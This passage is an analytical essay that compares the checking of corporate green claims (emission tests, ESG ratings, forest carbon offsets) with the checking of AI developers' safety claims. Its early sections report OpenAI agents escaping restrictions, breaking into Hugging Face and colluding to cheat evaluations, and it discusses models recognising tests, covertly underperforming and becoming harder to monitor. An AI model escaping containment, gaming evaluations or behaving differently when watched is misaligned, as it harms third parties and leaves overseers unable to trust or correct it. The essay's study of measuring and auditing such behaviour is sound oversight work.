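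The most awkward statement came on 20 July, in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company described how another internal model had escaped its restrictions earlier in the year, and said it had seen no "serious circumvention of safeguards" since giving staff access to that model again. On the same day, OpenAI's investigators linked the company's agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The statement may have been true of the model it described, but readers would have taken it very differently if they had known about that link. OpenAI disclosed the link publicly the next day, a short delay for a company that also had to warn the victim.

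The incident contradicted the impression the three statements gave that OpenAI had its models under control. It didn't strictly contradict the statements themselves, because none of them promised that a model under test could not get out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was.

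The inquiry was also less independent than the Volkswagen tests. The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. More seriously, OpenAI supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts they studied, and the agreed scope excluded whether its safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it is no evidence that OpenAI could now contain them. Hugging Face had its own evidence and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public would have depended on OpenAI to disclose the escape.

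### When a model recognizes the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect a test, but an AI model may work out from the wording of a task that someone is probably testing it, without anyone writing such software. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

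Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks, recognizes 80 percent of tests as tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes one. Testers will see it misbehave in only 2 percent of tests. In general, they will see a rate of *r*(1 − *a*), where *r* is the true rate and *a* is the share of tests the model recognizes. Running more tests of the same kind won't remove this bias, and nobody can correct for it without knowing *a*.

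Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had identified their situation as a test, and many attacked in order to pass it. A bad result is still a reason for concern because it shows what a model can do in pursuit of a high score, but neither good nor bad results reliably show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

The obvious remedy is to measure outside the laboratory, as the West Virginia engineers did. OpenAI does something like this when it takes past ChatGPT conversations, has a new model write the last reply, and counts how many replies break its rules. In its system card, OpenAI forecast that Sol would break the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. When OpenAI used the method on an older model, the forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the actual rates. Because the prompts come from real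 users, they contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

Independent checks are difficult because the company controls the data and systems that an outside tester would need. Only OpenAI has its users' conversations, and it can't simply hand them over because they are private. An outside tester could still choose the sample, run the test on OpenAI's computers and publish only the rates. METR thinks that checking whether a model has learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, and no developer is required to give METR that access.

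### Why a catastrophe has no meter

A car emits nitrogen oxides on every trip, and a chatbot used by millions of people will produce some abusive replies every day. Outsiders can therefore measure both continually and compare the results with a claim. But a safety framework mostly covers events that have never happened, such as someone using a model to help start an epidemic.

The absence of a disaster is weak evidence of safety. If one developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 10 percent chance, their chances of a clean record after five years are 95 percent and 59 percent. Someone who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be either kind should, after five years without a catastrophe, favor the safer kind by only about 1.6 to 1. Even those odds are too high, because developers replace their models every few months, and a clean record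 with one model is little evidence about the next.

Aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by counting near misses, and AI developers could do the same. In the Hugging Face case, 54 days passed between an agent's first unauthorized access to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to the wider attack. A developer could publish that interval for every escape, along with the total number of escapes and how many its own monitoring caught. These figures would not measure the chance of a catastrophe, and a developer with poor monitoring would report few escapes. Outsiders could partly correct for this underreporting by staging escapes without warning and recording how long the developer took to notice.

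Independent measurement therefore transfers partly from greenwashing to AI safety. It works for harms that happen often, if outsiders choose the sample and the developer can't give the model information about the test in advance. It works for containment only if the developer makes a promise specific enough to be broken, such as detecting any escape within an hour. For catastrophes, outsiders can measure a model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards, but they have to infer the risk itself from those measurements.

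## Ratings that disagree

Few investors have time to check a company's claims one by one, so many buy ESG ratings, which are scores that private agencies give companies for their environmental, social and governance performance. By 2020, more than 3,000 investors with over $100 trillion in combined assets had promised to take such performance into account. The agencies often disagree about which companies perform well, which makes it harder to use their ratings as a check on greenwashing. The organizations that have begun to rate AI developers often disagree too.

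### How an agency builds a rating

An agency starts by choosing which attributes of a company count, such as emissions, labour practices or lobbying. It then needs an indicator for each attribute. For labour practices, it might use the share of staff who leave each year or the number of lawsuits that workers bring. Finally, it gives each attribute a weight and adds up the results. If *C* is a company's score on an attribute and *w* is the weight, the rating is approximately

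*R* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*C*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*C*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>m</sub>*C*<sub>m</sub>

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ESG ratings from six agencies (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) for the 924 companies that all six had rated in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For credit ratings, the correlation is about 0.99. But credit agencies all try to predict whether a borrower will default, while there is no agreed definition of good ESG performance.

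Ratings with a correlation of 0.54 can still differ widely. Another agency rated some companies in Sustainalytics' top tenth below average. The agencies agreed most about the environment (an average correlation of 0.53) and least about governance (0.30).

The rating agencies disagreed even about matters of public record, such as whether the same person is a company's chief executive and its chair. Their scores on this had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's tended to reach opposite conclusions.

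### Splitting a disagreement into parts

Berg and colleagues divide the difference between two ratings into scope, measurement and weight. Ratings diverge in scope when one agency rates an attribute that the other ignores, in measurement when the agencies score the same attribute differently, and in weight when they give it different importance.

Suppose raters A and B each score the same company by how many standard deviations it is above or below average. Rater A judges labour practices by staff turnover, which is low, while rater B judges them by the number of lawsuits, which is high. Only rater A considers lobbying.

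| Attribute | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight | Shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Labour practices | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lobbying | 1.0 | 0.2 | Not rated | None | None |

Rater A gives the company 0.9 and rater B gives it −0.1, a difference of 1.0. To find out why they differ, an analyst needs a common set of weights. Berg and colleagues estimate these from the two agencies' data, but this example uses the midpoints between the two raters' weights.

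- Scope accounts for 0.20, which is the lobbying score multiplied by its weight (1.0 × 0.2).
- Measurement accounts for 0.65. This is the difference in scores on the attributes both raters cover, multiplied by the shared weights: (1.0 − 0.5) × 0.5 + (0.5 + 0.5) × 0.4.
- Weight accounts for the remaining 0.15. For each attribute that both raters cover, the analyst calculates *C*<sub>A</sub>(*w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*\*) − *C*<sub>B</sub>(*w*<sub>B</sub> − *w*\*), where *w*\* is the shared weight, and adds the results.

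If rater B adopted rater A's weights, the gap would shrink only from 1.0 to 0.7, because most of it comes from the raters' different scores on emissions and labour practices.

Across many companies, the share of the disagreement due to each part is that part's covariance with the total difference, divided by the variance of the total difference (Wang 2022, *The Divergence of ESG Ratings*). A part gets a large share if it tends to be large and have the same sign as the total difference when the two ratings are far apart. It can get a negative share if it usually narrows the gap.

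Averaged over all 15 pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56 percent of the divergence, scope for 38 percent and weight for 6 percent, but these shares varied widely between pairs. KLD and MSCI belong to the same company and probably use similar data, so measurement accounted for just 17 percent of their divergence and scope for 81 percent.

To compare the ratings, Berg and colleagues had to sort 709 indicators into 64 categories, and the split between scope, measurement and weight depends partly on how broad those categories are. If they had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have had none in common, and scope would have explained all the disagreement. With 26 broader categories, measurement's share rose to 60 percent. With a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight mattered little whichever method they used, so getting agencies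 to agree on weights would do very little to reduce the disagreement.

The 56 percent figure for measurement includes both mistakes and differences in the choice of indicator. Staff turnover and lawsuits, for example, are both reasonable indicators of labour practices, and a company may do well on one and badly on the other. An agency that gets a chief executive's job title wrong has made a mistake.

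### The rater effect

An agency that rates a company highly in one category tends to rate it highly in others. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, known in psychology as the halo effect. The company and category being rated explained 47 percent of the variation in scores. Adding each agency's general view of each company raised this to 62 percent.

One possible cause is that agencies assign analysts to companies instead of topics. An analyst who admires a company's climate policy may then read its human rights policy generously. Another possible cause is that some agencies won't give a company a good score on a question it left blank in their questionnaire, however well it performs. A company that ignores the questionnaire therefore does badly on many topics at once.

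Investors sometimes average several ratings, hoping the errors will cancel out. The rater effect makes this less reliable, because errors that come from an agency's general opinion of a company are not random.

### Why more information may not settle it

Researchers had known about the disagreement for some time. In *Do Ratings of Firms Converge?* (2016), Chatterji, Durand and colleagues compared six raters and found surprisingly little agreement, even after adjusting for the raters' different definitions of social responsibility. They had only a small part of the underlying data, so they couldn't tell how much of the disagreement came from definitions and how much from measurement.

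Making companies publish more may not bring their ratings closer together. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. The result also held when countries made disclosure mandatory, so it is less likely to be explained by controversial companies choosing to publish more. Raters also disagreed more about outcomes, such as emissions, than about policies.

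Disclosure can increase disagreement among raters even as it leaves them better informed. If a company publishes nothing about its water use, raters may all fall back on an industry average or a low score. Once it publishes ten figures, each rater has to decide which ones matter and what counts as good. A rise in disagreement therefore isn't evidence that disclosure has failed.

### When disagreement is useful

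Some disagreement is useful because investors want different things. An investor who cares mainly about the climate should use a different rating from one who cares mainly about child labour. Berg and colleagues accept disagreement about scope and weight but not about measurement, because they think ratings should rest on facts that anyone can check. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing the ratings because they think it would lock in an imperfect measure and help companies manipulate it.

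This defence works only if buyers know what each rating measures. An investor who sees only a letter grade can't tell whether it reflects low emissions or a well-run board.

The European Union has tried to solve that problem without telling agencies how to rate. Its regulation on ESG ratings, adopted in 2024, has applied since 2 July 2026. Agencies that sell ratings in the EU need authorization, and the European Securities and Markets Authority supervises them. They must publish their methods and data sources, manage conflicts of interest and keep ratings separate from businesses such as consulting. An agency that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one rating must disclose the weight of each. Larger agencies already in the market have until early November 2026 to apply for authorization, so it is too soon to judge the results.

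The regulation should make differences of scope and weight easier to see. It will probably do less about differences in measurement, because two agencies can still score the same company's labour practices in opposite ways if each explains its method. In a later article, also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) expects the divergence to persist because ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single outcome to predict.

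### Who rates AI developers

AI safety ratings have the same problem. A credit agency can eventually check its ratings against defaults, but nobody can wait for a series of AI catastrophes to find out which safety rating was best. The ratings below assess how well developers manage risk, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what developers disclose.

| Rating | What it covers | Evidence | Who grades |
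|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | 37 indicators in six areas, from bug bounties to military use | Public documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey of the companies | Seven outside experts, who volunteer |
| SaferAI's ratings | How developers plan to identify, analyse, treat and govern risks | Published safety frameworks | SaferAI's researchers |
| AI Lab Watch | What developers do to avert catastrophes | Public information, last updated in September 2025 | Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the site |

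Stein-Perlman also runs a newer site, AI Safety Claims, which examines companies' arguments that their models are safe.

Investors pay for ESG ratings. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, is a non-profit that depends on donations, and SaferAI is also a non-profit. Non-profit status removes one reason to flatter the companies, but donors and staff have views of their own. The institute campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI. Elon Musk, an early donor, contributed $10 million in 2015, but the institute's panel still gave his company xAI a failing grade in 2026.

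The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, ranked Anthropic first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai came fifth and Alibaba Cloud sixth, both with a D−, but the difference between their scores of 0.88 and 0.87 is too small to be meaningful. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Reviewers graded only the areas they knew about and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades. The evidence ended on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grade doesn't reflect the Hugging Face incident the following month. Two ratings of the same company can therefore also disagree because their evidence ends on different dates, a cause that the split into scope, measurement and weight leaves out.

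### Would different weights change the ranking?

The index's published grades let readers test how much its ranking depends on the weights given to its six areas. In all six, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. Almost any weights would therefore put these four companies in the same order. The main exception is giving almost all the weight to risk assessment, because OpenAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic in that area, although both got a C+.

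The choice of areas matters more lower in the ranking. xAI got an F for "current harms", an area that includes safety benchmarks, privacy and responses to incidents, while Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−. A reader who cares only about future catastrophes might leave this area out. Averaging the letter grades for the other five areas moves xAI from seventh place to fifth. The three companies' averages are close, so rounding may affect the result.

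Some disagreements are about whether a practice is good at all. The index includes military use of AI, and its reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". Someone who thinks democracies need the best AI for their defence might give Anthropic credit for the same work. Berg and colleagues' method assumes that no attribute has a negative weight, so it would misclassify this disagreement.

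The institute also grades companies on whether they did two things it asked them to do: answer its survey and endorse an October 2025 statement it organized, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. These are two of the ten indicators for information sharing. They probably affect the overall scores only slightly, but outsiders can't calculate the effect without fixed weights.

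The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them, so this doesn't show that answering raised anyone's grade. But xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't answer. As with the ESG questionnaires, it is hard to tell whether a company that doesn't answer has worse practices or has only given the graders less evidence of good ones. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this difficulty and adds that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

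### How far the AI ratings agree

Five developers appear in both the institute's and SaferAI's July 2025 ratings. The table shows the two rankings of these developers, with SaferAI's scores in parentheses, followed by two results from the 2026 index.

| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2026 | Index grade for safety framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (35%) | 1 | 1 | B− |
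| OpenAI | 2 (33%) | 2 | 2 | C+ |
| Meta | 3 (22%) | 5 | 4 | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 4 (20%) | 3 | 3 | C |
| xAI | 5 (18%) | 4 | 5 | D |

The table ranks these five companies only against each other. The two 2025 rankings have a correlation of 0.7, which is as high as the correlation between the two ESG agencies that agree most. But if both organizations had ranked the five companies at random, they would have agreed at least this well about 12 percent of the time.

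Meta accounts for most of the difference, since SaferAI ranked it third and the institute ranked it last. Scope is the most likely reason, because SaferAI judged only Meta's written framework, while the institute also judged its conduct, governance and products. Measurement could also have contributed. SaferAI's scores for Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI were only four points apart, so a few stricter judgements would have changed their order.

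The institute's panel grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, but assigns its own scores. If both organizations graded the same frameworks in the same month, their ratings would have nearly the same scope, so any difference would come from measurement or weight. The 2026 panel ranked the five frameworks in the same order as SaferAI had a year earlier, except that it put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. This suggests the two organizations read frameworks in much the same way, but several of the companies had rewritten theirs between the two ratings.

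Agreement between raters is also weaker evidence when they share sources. The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, and Stein-Perlman put Anthropic first too. The three raters share material, so their opinions aren't independent of one another, and neither are KLD's and MSCI's.

Even when raters share a scope, they have to decide how to treat missing documents. None of the three Chinese companies in the index had published a safety framework. The panel still gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D− on safety frameworks, largely because of the Chinese regulations they operate under, while DeepSeek got an F. A rater that read only published frameworks would have had nothing to grade. Here raters can disagree only over whether a company deserves an F or a D−. They have more to disagree about with Anthropic, whose framework the panel praised for promising outside audits and criticized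 for weakening the company's pledge to pause. If Christensen and colleagues' finding holds for AI, raters will disagree most about the developers that publish most.

The raters agree more clearly that even the best companies score low. SaferAI gave no company more than 35 percent in 2025, and the institute gave none more than a C+ in 2026. A correlation would miss this agreement because it compares only relative positions. For a government deciding whether to rely on voluntary promises, the low scores matter more than whether Meta is third or fifth. But both organizations worry about catastrophic risks and set their standards accordingly, so a rater less worried about those risks might give Anthropic an A for the same evidence.

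### Too few companies for statistics

Berg and colleagues could estimate each agency's weights because they had 924 companies. The AI Safety Index rates only 9 companies, on 37 indicators. Even with a score for every indicator, there would be 37 weights to estimate from 9 ratings, so countless sets of weights would fit perfectly. Testing more models wouldn't add ratings, because each rating applies to a whole company.

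The few companies also fall into groups, which can make raters look more consistent than they are. In the 2026 index, three companies scored 2.01 or more and the other six scored 1.32 or less. If two raters agreed on which three companies lead but ordered the companies within each group at random, their rankings of all nine would still have an average correlation of about 0.68, well above the ESG average. A high correlation might therefore show only that both raters can tell the leading group from the rest, for example Anthropic from Mistral. To choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, a customer would need to know how well raters agree within the leading group, and three companies are too few to show that.

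The index's own reviewers may disagree with one another, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders can't test for a rater effect or tell whether a C came from seven Cs or from a mixture of As and Fs. Publishing the grades without names would solve much of this, although readers might guess who gave some of them.

Berg and colleagues' split of rating disagreements into scope, measurement and weight can also be used to compare two ratings of one AI company. Their percentages do not apply to AI, and there are too few developers to estimate new ones. Berg and colleagues had to separate the three sources statistically, but AI raters can show them directly by publishing each indicator's score, its weight and the date their evidence ended. A reader could then trace a disagreement about Meta, for example, to the indicator that caused it and check that indicator against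 Meta's own documents.

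## Carbon offsets and claims measured against a baseline

Carbon offsets are harder to judge than a company's own emissions, which someone could measure even though two ESG raters may disagree about them. An offset is a credit for emissions that somebody else has avoided or removed, and its value usually depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

### From a forest to a "carbon neutral" claim

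Many offsets come from projects to protect tropical forests, known as REDD+ projects ("reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation"). Verra, which has certified more of these voluntary projects than any other organization, describes how they earn credits. The developer studies the surrounding region and predicts how much forest would disappear without the project. This prediction is the baseline. An outside auditor checks it, and Verra registers the project. Every few years the developer measures how much forest has actually been lost, and an auditor checks the measurement. Verra then issues one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide by which emissions fell below the baseline.

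A company buys the credits, cancels them so nobody else can use them, and subtracts them from its own emissions. If nothing is left, it may call itself or its product "carbon neutral". Since September 2026, however, European Union rules have barred such claims about products if they rely on offsets.

The subtraction makes sense only if the credits meet several conditions:

- **Additionality:** the benefit would not have occurred without the money from the credits.
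- **A realistic baseline:** the developer has not exaggerated the losses that the project prevented.
- **No leakage:** loggers have not simply moved to the forest next door.
- **Permanence:** the carbon stays in the trees, and a later fire does not release it.

Suppose a developer predicts that 1,000 hectares of forest will disappear, and satellite images later show a loss of 100. The developer gets credit for saving 900. Losses in similar forest outside the project suggest that the project area would have lost only 150 hectares without the project. The project therefore saved 50 hectares, and about 94 percent of its credits have no support.

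If *B* is the baseline, *C* the loss estimated from matched forest and *L* the actual loss, the unsupported share of the credits is (*B* − *C*)/(*B* − *L*). An auditor could confirm *L* to the nearest hectare and still miss the error, which is in *B*. Patrolling the forest to save one more hectare earns a project the same credit as adding a hectare to the predicted loss in a spreadsheet, which is easier.

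The project in this example still cut deforestation by a third. A project can do real good and sell mostly empty credits.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt the baselines

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a protected forest without protection, so researchers construct a comparison. West, Börner and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, built a "synthetic control" for each of 12 projects. They took rural properties outside the projects and weighted them to match the project's earlier forest loss and resemble it in accessibility and terrain. They then compared forest loss in each project with loss in its synthetic control while the project was running.

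Only four projects consistently lost less forest than their controls, and only one of those differences was statistically significant. Almost all the developers had assumed that deforestation would continue at its past rate. But Brazil's government had begun a successful campaign against deforestation in 2004, so the projects could earn credits for a decline that public policy had caused. The exception, a project on the land of the Suruí people, used a model developed with local participation, and its baseline was lower than the deforestation in its control area. The project still failed to keep out illegal loggers and miners.

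*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to six other countries, none of which had seen a fall in deforestation like Brazil's. The developers of 18 projects had predicted up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the controls supported only 5.5 million, or about 6 percent. The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the gap: developers honestly misjudged the threat, the rules fixed baselines for ten years while conditions changed, or developers inflated baselines to sell more credits. The comparison can't show how much each contributed.

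A baseline set by a regulator can also be inaccurate. California lets polluters meet part of their legal obligations with forest credits. Its regulator doesn't let forest owners claim that they would otherwise have cut their forests below the average carbon stock for their region. But the averages combine different kinds of forest. Suppose one kind naturally holds 140 tonnes per acre, another holds 60, and the regulator's average is 100. An owner of the first kind can earn 40 credits per acre without changing anything, while an owner of the second doesn't join the program.

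Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, recalculated the averages for 65 projects using forests with a similar mix of species. They found that 29 percent of the credits examined, worth about $410 million, were excess, with a margin of error from 20 to 38 percent. This figure covers only the error in the averages, not whether the owners would have cut down any trees.

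Wind farms allow a simpler comparison. The United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism gave credits to wind farms in developing countries on the grounds that they would not have been profitable otherwise. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) looked for Indian wind farms that received credits even though developers went ahead without them on a smaller farm in a less windy place, farther from the grid, in the same state and year. At Jangi in Gujarat, for example, a 91.8-megawatt farm received credits while developers built a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away without any.

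Of the 476 farms with credits, 257 were better prospects in this sense than an unsubsidized farm, and they received 52 percent of the credits. That share is a minimum, because the test misses a profitable farm if nobody built a worse unsubsidized one nearby that year. Handing out the credits by lottery would have given fewer of them to farms that clearly didn't need them.

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects and estimated that only about 16 percent of the credits represented real cuts in emissions.

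| Type of project | Share of credits that represented real cuts |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF<sub>6</sub>, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Distributing efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant effect |
| Improved forest management in the United States | No significant effect |

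The overall figure is strict because it counts "no significant effect" as zero, even though a study can miss a small benefit. It also covers only about a fifth of all credits issued. Even the most successful type of project, destroying HFC-23, had a baseline problem. Some factories produced more of the gas when they could earn credits for destroying it, which raised their actual baseline as well as the reported one.

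### The case for the certifiers

Verra called both of West's studies "patently unreliable". It objected that the controls did not account for forest type, farming practices or access to markets, and that they probably faced little threat of deforestation, whereas developers choose forests in danger. Verra also pointed out, correctly, that it issues credits only after measuring results, but the measured loss is still subtracted from a predicted one.

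Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) criticized the six-country study in more detail in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Several of them worked for a forest-mapping company and one belonged to a Verra advisory group, but their objections deserve an answer regardless. Three of the four controls for a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo were mostly savanna. Omitting one step of the matching reversed the results for seven sites. West and colleagues also compared their estimates with the 89 million credits that developers predicted instead of the 65 million that Verra issued. Correcting this and another calculation error would raise the supported share of credits from 6.1 to 9.8 percent.

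The critics also thought that the satellite data understated the projects' success. If the data detect a share *d* of real deforestation and wrongly flag a share *f* of standing forest as deforested, the measured difference between two sites is the true difference multiplied by (*d* − *f*). A project that saved 100 hectares would seem to have saved 83 with published values for wet tropical forest (0.83 and 0.002), but only 11 with values for drier parts of Africa (0.19 and 0.08).

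*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. It found that 36 had slowed deforestation, but that the 44 together had claimed 10.7 times as much benefit as the evaluations supported. Without the nine biggest issuers, the ratio was about 4. One widely used satellite dataset showed more deforestation inside the projects than the developers' own maps did, so poor detection doesn't explain the gap in evaluations that used it. But Mitchard and colleagues had criticized a different dataset, so this doesn't fully vindicate West's figures.

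Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, tested Verra's argument about missing local factors. Travel time to the nearest town had the strongest influence of the factors they could measure. If researchers had overlooked a factor just as strong, 13 of 23 projects would still have claimed too much, and six would have done so even if that factor were three times as strong.

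Verra did consider one study mostly reliable: *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (2022), also led by Guizar-Coutiño. It found 47 percent less deforestation in 40 projects than in matched forest. Probst and colleagues calculated that even these results support only 42 percent of the credits.

The evidence is strong that developers claimed far too much in total, but weaker on how much any one of them overclaimed. For the 26 projects that both West's and Guizar-Coutiño's teams studied, the two sets of project estimates had a correlation of only 0.4. Probst's and Swinfield's reviews are also not fully independent, since West is an author of both.

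### Who chooses the baseline

Developers used to choose the "reference area" on which they based their predictions. Swinfield and colleagues found that these areas were usually easier to reach and less forested than the projects, both of which make deforestation more likely. For one project in Peru, the average travel time was 25.5 hours inside the project and 13.8 hours in its reference area. Developers could also choose among several approved prediction methods, and some of those they didn't use would have given more credible results.

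Everyone involved in the sale gains from a generous baseline. The developer has more credits to sell, the buyer pays less for each one, and the certifier gets more business. A company that buys credits to call itself carbon neutral can make the claim whether or not they represent real cuts, so unlike buyers in most markets, it has little reason to complain if it receives a tenth of what it paid for. The people harmed by the extra emissions have no part in the sale.

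Newer rules remove some of this freedom. Under Verra's VM0048 method and a rival standard, ART TREES, independent data providers calculate the baseline from average deforestation across a jurisdiction over the previous five or six years. Swinfield and colleagues welcome this change but note that the baseline is still a prediction, and actual deforestation has differed from such predictions by as much as 100 percent. Governments may also be keener to join when they expect deforestation to fall anyway. The researchers would prefer that credits be issued only after each project is compared with matched forest over the same years. Some tree-planting and forest-management standards have begun to do this.

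Approval has become stricter too. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market assesses a crediting programme and then each of its methods before credits can carry the council's label, according to *Global Carbon Council achieves ICVCM CCP Eligibility approval*, a company press release on Zawya. But disputes continue. In October 2026, more than 130 groups demanded the suspension of the first credits issued under the Paris Agreement's mechanism, which came from a cookstove project in Myanmar, according to Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026). The groups' objections are so far only allegations.

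### "Safer than our last model"

AI developers often measure safety against their own earlier models. OpenAI reported that deception fell from 4.8 percent of answers with o3 to 2.1 percent with a version of GPT-5. The GPT-5 system card lists the older model that each version succeeds. An earlier model is a better baseline than a forest developer's prediction, because it exists and people can test it. But OpenAI chose both the comparison and the test, and a predecessor that behaves badly is easy to improve on.

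Even with a lower rate of deception, the new model would give more deceptive answers in total if people used it more than about 2.3 times as much as the old one. Similarly, a manufacturer's total emissions can still rise if it cuts emissions per car but sells many more cars.

The comparison can also mislead if the new model is harder to monitor. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had lower "monitorability", or how easily overseers can detect misbehaviour, than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra was better aligned than earlier models, but the company also said it probably would not notice if Astra covertly underperformed.

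If two models misbehave equally often, but testers catch 80 percent of the old model's misbehaviour and only 40 percent of the new one's, the measured rate will halve even though behaviour hasn't improved. Mitchard and colleagues described the same kind of error in satellite data. Nobody has shown that such an error explains Astra's results, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a comparison that made its new model look worse.

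In other cases, a developer claims only that a model is no worse than earlier ones. When it released GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) said it had found no "significant increase in safety risk compared to existing models". A series of such claims can hide a growing risk. If each of ten releases raised a risk by 5 percent, tests might be too imprecise to detect any single increase, but the risk would be 63 percent higher after the tenth release than before the first. Comparing every release with the same older model would make the increase easier to see.

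### Marginal risk and competitors

A developer may argue that its model poses little marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what already exists. Marginal risk is the right thing to consider in some decisions. A model that repeats instructions found in any library, for example, probably does little extra harm. But the estimate of marginal risk depends on what the developer counts as already available.

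Marginal risk also depends on what other developers have done. Suppose five companies release similar models, each of which would give an attacker all the help they need. Withdrawing any one model would not reduce the risk, so each company could truthfully say that its marginal risk was zero, even though the five companies together had created all of the risk.

Some safety frameworks have included this reasoning. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI had to announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, under which the company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and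 argue for regulation to the US government.

A reasonable argument for these clauses is that a company's restraint achieves less if attackers can get the same help from a rival, much as protecting one forest achieves less if loggers move to another. But a company that could save money or win customers by relaxing its safeguards should not decide whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. If it relaxes its own, other companies may have grounds to use their clauses too, and the least careful developer would then set the baseline.

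### Fixing the baseline in advance

A developer could avoid much of this by committing to a baseline before it has any results. It would name the older model, the tests, the settings and the size of change that counts as an improvement, and deposit this plan with an outside body. It would also keep the older model available to testers after withdrawing it from sale. The plan would have to cover every major release. Otherwise the developer could choose which releases to compare, much as California's forest owners could exploit a baseline they had not set by choosing which forests to enrol.

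| Claim | Baseline to fix in advance | Data that outsiders need |
|---|---|---|
| "Safer than our last model" | A named older model, used for several years | Equal access to both models, all test results and the amount of use |
| "It adds little risk" | The tools available to an attacker on a stated date | Results from people attempting the same task with and without the model |
| "A rival has already released this danger" | The rival's abilities and safeguards, as measured by an outside body | Tests of both companies' models under the same conditions |

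AI developers can also assign users at random to an old or a new model and count the harmful answers in each group, a kind of experiment that is rarely possible with forests. Only 9 of the 65 studies that Probst and colleagues reviewed were randomized trials. In one, researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 Indian households and found no significant saving in firewood. Forty percent of the households with new stoves kept using their old ones, which a laboratory test would not have revealed.

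Rival companies can set tests for one another, but they need equal access to the models. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each tested the other's models. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude 4 models slightly outperformed its own o3 on one test of handling conflicting instructions, so a rival's test can produce results unfavorable to the tester. But Anthropic decided not to focus on precise comparisons, partly because it had more access to, and experience with, its own models. A government institute with the same access to both companies' models could compare them better, and could also judge whether a competitor clause applied.

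The method works better for comparing two AI models than for comparing forests, because testers can run both models on the same tasks. But it can't establish how much a release changes the chance of a catastrophe, because researchers have no matched world without the model to compare with ours.

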